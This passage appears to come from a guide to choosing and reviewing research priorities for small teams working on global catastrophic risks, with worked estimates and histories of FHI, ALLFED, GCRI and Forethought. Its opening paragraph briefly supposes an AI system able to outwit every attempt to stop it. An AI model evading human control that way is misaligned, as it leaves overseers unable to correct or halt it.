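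Many harms from AI fall well short of the worst risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes four kinds of resilience, all of which could help in an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power company. The company could resist the attack by fixing weaknesses in its software. Hospitals could absorb it by running on generators, the company could recover by restoring clean copies of its systems, and engineers could adapt by keeping critical controls off the internet. The generators would also help in a storm. These measures would do little against an AI system that could outwit every attempt to stop it, so coping with the worst AI risks is a weak substitute for averting them.

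### Whether protection makes people careless

Resilient foods could create a moral hazard if governments kept more nuclear weapons, or became more willing to use them, because they thought the world could survive a nuclear winter.

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to measure this moral hazard from what happened when scientists first warned of nuclear winter. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said the studies were one reason for reducing the country's arsenal. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. The researchers think this would have reduced the damage from a war by only about 10%, since the warheads removed would have hit less populated places. Meanwhile, the expected death toll had risen roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Dividing the 10% fall in damage by a 1,000% rise in expected deaths gives 0.01, so they conclude that moral hazard would reduce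 a food plan's benefit by about 1%. The survey version of their model uses an average of 4%, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%, partly because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

The 1% figure looks too low even if the history is right. If fear of nuclear winter reduced the damage by 10%, removing that fear could reverse the whole reduction and make a war about 11% worse. A food plan that would otherwise prevent 30% of a war's long-term harm would then prevent only 22%, because the remaining harm would be 0.7 × 1.11, or 78% of the original. The plan would lose about a quarter of its benefit but would still be worth having. A war would have to become 43% worse to cancel the benefit. This estimate rests on a single episode and covers only the size of arsenals. If a food plan also made war more likely, the loss would be greater.

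CEARCH raises a second danger, that a rival might see a country's preparations for nuclear winter as preparations for war. It thinks neither problem is likely to affect broader work on food security. Volcanoes are the main source of risk in CEARCH's model, and storing food doesn't make eruptions more likely. Some experts it consulted advised campaigners to talk about food resilience in general rather than about surviving a catastrophic cooling. A plan for general food resilience would also cover the smaller shortages that are more likely to come first.

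## Dividing a small team's time and reviewing the choice

A team that has compared its options can turn the comparison into a plan in six steps:

1. Shortlist five to ten projects. Each should name a risk, a stage and a product, such as a plan for sharing out food in one country after a failed harvest. "Volcanoes" is too vague to compare with anything.
2. Estimate the marginal value of a researcher-year on each project, in the same unit for all of them.
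3. Adjust the estimates for what this particular team knows and whom it can reach.
4. Set a minimum effort per project, and drop any project that the team can't staff at that level.
5. Choose, and write down the figures and the reasons.
6. Fix a date for a review, and decide in advance which results would change the plan.

A small team can make its shortlist with a filter that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) used. According to Sandberg, FHI's stated policy by 2016 was to pursue questions that were critically important and unduly neglected, and that its researchers had some idea how to answer. The last condition removes many neglected risks, because it is often easier to see that a risk is neglected than to know what to do about it.

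### From a finding to an effect

Research protects people only if it produces something usable and somebody then uses it. A project's expected value is therefore:

chance of a usable finding × chance that someone acts on it × size of the effect

The size of the effect has to allow for the catastrophe probably not happening. If a food plan would save a million people in a famine, and the chance of that famine while the plan is in force is 1 in 1,000, the plan saves 1,000 lives on average. The next table uses invented figures for one researcher-year by an average team:

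| Project | Usable finding | Someone acts | Lives saved on average if they do | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-sharing plan for one country | 50% | 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Design for a network that detects new diseases | 40% | 10% | 2,000 | 80 |
| Study of eruptions near trade routes | 20% | 5% | 4,000 | 40 |

Adjusting for the team's own skills and access can move the disease network out of first place. Suppose one of the five researchers used to work in the food ministry and knows who would read the plan. The chance that someone acts on it might then be 25%, which would raise the plan's value to 125 lives. If nobody on the team knows any genetics, the chance of a usable design for the disease network might be only 20%, which would lower the network's value to 40 lives.

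Seth Baum, who runs GCRI, declines to rank the catastrophic risks by tractability because so much depends on a person's background. Work on nuclear weapons policy mostly calls for advanced training in both international security and catastrophic risk. Tractability also depends on how many people have to act. Baum thinks a few well-placed individuals could do the most about nuclear weapons, since an American president alone can order a launch, and the least about climate change, since emissions come from so many countries and industries. A finding about launch procedures may therefore be useful to only a handful of people, and a team that can't reach any of them should enter a chance close to zero.

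Because the factors multiply, raising the chance of action from 10% to 15% is worth as much as raising the chance of a usable finding from 50% to 75%. A few conversations with officials may achieve that improvement with less work than months of extra analysis. The team can also learn from them which questions officials want answered.

A team has little evidence to guide the figures it enters. In its plans for 2019, GCRI warned that risk analysis can be difficult and expensive, may reach no definite conclusion, and may not influence decision-makers. Its staff were also questioning whether their slow interviews with AI experts were worth the time. CEARCH's experts gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a major policy change, or about 2.5% per person-year. The food plan in the table has a 5% chance of leading to action before the adjustment and 12.5% after it, so a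 team should have a good reason for entering figures that high.

The table also assumes that nobody else would have done the work, but often somebody would have done it later. If a food plan stays useful for 20 years, and another group would have written the same plan four years from now, the team has added four years of protection, a fifth of the apparent value. This correction is usually small for a neglected risk and large for one that many groups work on.

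### The cost of keeping up

Every topic takes some time before it yields anything, because somebody has to read the new papers, go to the meetings and stay in touch with the officials concerned. If this takes half of one researcher's time for each topic, a team of five that covers five topics spends half its time on keeping up, and one that covers two topics spends a fifth. At the $80,000 that ALLFED (2025) budgets for one full-time researcher with support, keeping up with five topics would cost $200,000 a year out of $400,000.

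Diminishing returns, on the other hand, are a reason to spread out. The balance depends on how much other people have done. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that the topics are equally promising, and that others have already put R researcher-years into each. Another x years on a topic are then worth R × ln(1 + x/R), where 1 is the value of a researcher-year if returns never diminished. The last three columns give the team's total for a year:

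| Topics | Years of research per topic | Total if R = 1 | Total if R = 10 | Total if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Five researchers are too few to use up the good opportunities on a well-covered topic, so the team loses nothing by working only on that topic, and it saves the time it would spend keeping up with others. On an uncovered topic, they soon make up most of the field and start to run out of easy gains, so working on two or three topics is better than working on one. The column for R = 1 is the least reliable, because the logarithm fits new fields badly.

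An even split, with one researcher on each of five topics, is never the best plan in this table. It would be the best plan for uncovered topics if keeping up with each topic took only a tenth of a researcher-year, because five topics would then yield 3.2 and one would yield 1.8. It is plausible that keeping up would take that little time when the topics share a literature, as volcanic winter, nuclear winter and asteroid winter do.

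Real topics are seldom equally promising. When R is 1, splitting time equally between two topics beats spending it all on the better one only if the other is at least 55% as valuable. When R is 10, a split is worth considering only if the two are about equally valuable.

Another plan is to put four researchers on one topic and have the fifth run pilot studies. The four do 3.5 researcher-years of research a year, compared with 4.5 for the whole team, so a year of pilots takes one researcher-year away from the main topic. Suppose that year of pilots might find a topic worth twice as much, and everyone would then move to it. Ignoring diminishing returns, a team funded for three years can expect to do more valuable research by running the pilots if their chance of success is above 11%. With two years of funding, the chance has to be above 22%. With one year, the pilots aren't worthwhile unless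 the team passes the findings to somebody else.

A team should concentrate on one topic when it has a clear favourite, when many others have worked on the subject, or when its money will soon run out. It should divide its time between two or three topics when hardly anyone else works on them and the team can't tell which is best. Pilot projects suit a team with several years of secure funding and real doubts about its main topic.

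By these figures, one researcher working alone on a topic spends half the year keeping up with it, while two spend a quarter of their combined time. Two people per topic is therefore a sensible minimum. It also means the team doesn't have to learn a subject again when one person resigns.

### Why a field should spread out when a team need not

A whole field should spread its researchers across topics, just as a large enough budget should be spread across all three defence layers. If all the researchers worked on the most promising topic, they would use up its best opportunities and leave better ones elsewhere. A team of five that joins a well-covered topic barely changes the returns on further work there, so it can specialise completely. The field will still be diverse if other teams specialise in other things.

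The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, concentrates on the worst outcomes that advanced AI could bring, including conflict between powerful AI systems. It was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, according to its review (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). Hardly anyone would want the whole field to study only that subject, but having a few such groups makes the field better informed.

Funders can manage the overall mix of work better than researchers can. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge divided its 2025 grants among diplomacy, research and the capacity to mitigate risks. Founders Pledge says one grant put $250,000 towards a dialogue between the United States, Russia and China about nuclear weapons and catastrophic risks. A five-person research team split among the same three areas would average fewer than two people on each.

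A team can still choose its specialism by looking for what the field lacks, but it risks picking the same gap as other teams. Suppose five people work on a topic and 20 teams of five each decide, separately, to join them. The topic would then have 105 people, and the value of adding one more would have fallen to about a twentieth of what each team had expected. A short message to the other groups before starting would prevent most of this crowding.

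Comparing catastrophic risks with one another is itself a specialism. GCRI was founded to do this, but reported in its 2019 plans that its cross-risk work had never received significant funding, because donors almost always fund work on a particular risk. A team that wants to compare risks will probably have to pay for it out of money for something else.

### When the work has to be ready

Some dangers may arrive before a project is finished, and others may be decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should give the early ones more attention than their probability alone would justify. Only the people working now can prepare for a danger that comes soon, while people will have many more years to work on a later one.

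Cotton-Barratt's example was AI. The early scenario was human-level AI within 20 years, and the later one was AI 20 to 70 years away. With logarithmic returns, the value of a little extra work on the early scenario, divided by its value on the later one, is P × N × R:

- P is how likely the early scenario is compared with the later one.
- N is how well people can aim their work at the early scenario compared with the later one, since it is hard to see what a distant problem will need.
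- R is the total work that the later scenario will have received by the time it arrives, divided by the total for the early one.

Multiplying the median estimates from researchers at FHI gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, although the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

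This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that both fields grow exponentially and any boost to a field persists as it grows. The result then depends on P and how many times more work the later scenario has received so far, not on timing. The medians were 0.22 and 3, which makes early work worth 0.66 times as much as later work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results and favoured a portfolio of separate efforts, with somewhat more work on the early scenario.

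The inputs are weak because they rest on few estimates, eight for P and five for each of the others, all from colleagues. The first result is 3.3 with the median inputs, but it rises to about 25 if P is set to its highest estimate, 1.7, or falls to about 0.5 if R is set to its lowest, 1.4. The estimates are also eleven years old, and AI has advanced so fast since then that the early scenario, which runs to 2035, now looks far more likely. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the other medians still held, the results would be 15 and 3, both favouring early work.

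The same reasoning applies to risks with different timing. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a forum post, notes that asteroid risk is spread roughly evenly over time, so a result that comes five years late loses only five years of protection. It adds that the right work on a single risk can also depend on when the harm would occur. If climate change causes very large harm in the next decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than the slow build-up of warming, so a team worried about the next decade should study feedbacks.

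#### Work that can wait

Early work can be indirect. In 2014 Ord argued that setting a field's direction, building skills and attracting people are especially valuable early on because their benefits have time to grow. Most direct work on a distant danger can wait until people understand it better.

A newer reason for waiting is that AI systems may soon do much of the research. *Which questions can't we punt*, a post about AI strategy, guesses that the world's capacity for such research will be 100 times as large in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. It recommends working mainly on questions that people have to answer before then, and giving the others a quick first pass in case AI systems never do that research.

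One commenter replied that this should reduce work on the later questions but not end it. If there is a 50% chance that AI research will make a project redundant, and AI otherwise gives no help with it, the project keeps half its value. With logarithmic returns, a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. A field of 300 researchers with two equally important topics, one with no chance of becoming redundant and one with a 50% chance, would put 200 researchers on the first and 100 on the second.

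The reply defending the post accepted the arithmetic but argued that chances above 90% would often be realistic, while the commenter thought they would be rare. Another commenter pointed out that the argument covers work that is almost entirely thinking. Disease monitoring and defences against biological threats may need other inputs that take time, so a team that waits for better research may leave itself too little time to build anything.

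Slow projects can also be worth starting even when there might not be time to finish them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord allows about five years for a book to have an effect and puts the chance of AI transforming the world within that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Ord guesses that if someone's best project would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best after this discount in about half of cases, because the best option is often several times better than the next. A team that puts the chance at 50% should halve the value instead, and would more often prefer a quicker project.

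### How some groups chose

The histories of real groups show that funding can change a plan considerably. Nearly all of these accounts come from the groups themselves, several from appeals to donors, so they are better evidence of what the groups tried than of what they achieved.

#### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began in 2005 with three years of funding, and at first had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Unrestricted money was scarce, so FHI applied for academic grants, which were tied to particular topics. The first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers delivered what they had promised but kept some time for questions that interested them more. FHI produced 40 journal papers from November 2005 to July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the work may have served the grants rather than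 the institute's aims. Sandberg quotes one explanation from the time, that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots".

A later sponsor, the reinsurance company Amlin, wanted to know whether insurers endangered the whole industry by relying on the same few catastrophe models. The research was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which eventually handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

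FHI's most successful handover was in AI governance. A team that started in 2017 grew into the institute's largest, then left the university in 2021 to escape its bureaucracy and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In its annual report, GovAI (2025) announces new lines of research for 2026 and a larger presence in Washington, closer to the people who might use its work. Work on the subject therefore continued after FHI closed in April 2024.

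In 2018 FHI won a grant of £13.3 million with few restrictions, but the money didn't save it. Much of the grant went unspent because the university faculty it belonged to limited hiring and then froze it in 2020. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few conditions on topics is worth more than a large sum, and admits that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the university. A team inside a larger institution should therefore check that it will be allowed to hire people, as well as that it can pay them.

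#### ALLFED

ALLFED specialised in coping with catastrophes, mostly by working on food. One donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supplied most of its money for years. According to an appeal by ALLFED, it learned at the end of 2024 that it would receive far less because the fund was shifting towards AI safety. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 but still released sixteen papers that year.

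Specialising has brought ALLFED some identifiable users. For Singapore's food agency, it assessed how several global food failures would affect the country's import costs up to 2040. It is also campaigning for an American rule that would automatically pause biofuel production in a global food shock, so that people could eat the crops. ALLFED's *2025 - 2026 Organizational Strategy* includes plans to tie research more closely to policy, find a wider range of donors and ask policymakers for feedback. All three look sensible given its position.

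ALLFED has also moved into related subjects, such as keeping essential workers safe in a pandemic and running cars on gas made from wood. These follow from its aim, since food can't reach people if power and transport fail. But they also give its staff, which has shrunk, more topics to keep up with.

#### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

GCRI instead worked across the risks. Its plans for 2019 listed seven main topics, from nanotechnology to the aftermath of a catastrophe. AI was the largest, partly because many funders asked for it and partly because GCRI saw good opportunities there. If keeping up with each topic took half of one researcher's time, seven topics would need 3.5 full-time researchers. The real number was probably lower because the topics overlap, but GCRI reports that its core team had only five members at its peak in 2021–2022.

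By the end of 2024, Baum was the only person left at GCRI. Baum blamed people's preference for targeted work on single risks, but took full responsibility and wrote that GCRI could have done a lot differently. This doesn't show whether a narrower GCRI would have grown, and ALLFED, which was narrower, still lost half its budget.

#### Forethought

Forethought started in mid-2024 and reported at its launch that two wealthy donors had funded it until about March 2026. It looks for neglected questions about advanced AI, such as how a small group could use AI to seize power, does the early research, and tries to get others to continue it. Its approach is close to FHI's, but it usefully adds a staff member whose job is to find particular people to act on the findings and help them do it.

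Forethought's *Donate* page lists more than 20 research papers in the first year. It also says that the work led to a venture capital fund for AI safety, and that 80,000 Hours named it as one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems. The fund and the ranking suggest that people read the research, but they don't show that it reduced any risk. Forethought also had little reason to mention unused papers on a page that asks for donations.

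These histories are a reason for a new team to settle its funding before it plans its work. The team should ask how long the funding lasts, whether the funder restricts the topics, and what would happen if the largest donor left. Two years of restricted funding may rule out pilots, whatever the result of the calculation.

### Reviewing the plan

A yearly review is often sufficient. If each review takes five researchers a week, a yearly one uses about a tenth of a researcher-year. Quarterly reviews would use about four tenths, nearly as much as keeping up with another topic. Holding the review at least six months before the funding runs out leaves time for the results to shape the next application.

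At the review, the team should compare what each project would achieve from now on and ignore what it has already spent. It should also count the time needed to learn a new topic. Suppose a team does four researcher-years of research a year, and a new topic is worth 20% more per researcher-year but takes one researcher-year to learn. If a researcher-year on the current topic is worth 1 unit, moving gains 0.8 units a year, but the time spent learning loses 1.2 units. The team would take 18 months to make up that loss, so it should stay where it is if its money will last only another year.

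Some signs that an allocation is failing call for particular changes:

| Sign | Change |
|---|---|
| The team can't name anyone who would use the findings | Spend a month talking to possible users, then change the product or stop |
| Other researchers have entered the field | Hand the topic over, or keep only the part they leave out |
| Every estimate favours the team's existing work | Ask an outsider to redo the estimates |
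| Funders' conditions decide most of the topics | Limit the share of time for such work, and look for flexible money |
| Keeping up takes half the team's time | Drop the weakest topic |
| The review date arrives with no usable finding | Try one different approach briefly, then stop |

If nobody uses a team's findings, the topic may still be sound, but the team may have written for the wrong readers. Baum (2026) describes changing focus for this kind of reason after a career spent mainly advising officials. Baum concluded that such advice leaves out ordinary citizens and builds no political strength for the times when officials go wrong. Baum now studies how citizens organise, citing the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control and climate advocates who succeeded only after involving the public. This is one researcher's reading of history, and Baum accepts that public campaigns can also do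 harm, giving opposition to nuclear power as an example. Still, a team whose report goes unread could try a different audience before dropping the subject.

The arrival of other researchers is often a success, especially if the team set out to attract them, but it also lowers the value of staying. If returns are logarithmic, another researcher-year is worth a quarter as much once the total work in a field has grown fourfold. The team should check whether the newcomers are doing the same work, since a hundred people may be studying how to prevent a disaster while nobody studies how to cope with it.

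Bias is harder for a team to spot in its own estimates. ALLFED's published studies find that its kind of work compares well with both global health charities and AI safety. When a forum reader asked GCRI which research was most neglected, Baum gave answers that closely matched his own agenda, as he pointed out. GCRI has also acknowledged that its need for money creates a conflict of interest when it advises donors. This doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, because people naturally choose the work they think matters most. A team can test for this bias by working out how far the estimate for its current project would have to fall before another project looked better. If no result the team could plausibly get would lower the estimate that far, the team is staying on the project for some other reason.

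Handing over a topic works best when someone is ready to take it on and the team has something to give them. FHI's governance researchers took their subject with them when they left, so no one had to learn it again. A team can also pass on its contacts. JuanGarcia and colleagues report that in 2025 ALLFED took over Latin American contacts from the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales project. If nobody wants the topic, the team should spend its last few weeks on it writing down what it tried, including what failed, and whom it talked to. Otherwise the next people to take up the topic will probably spend their first year repeating the work.
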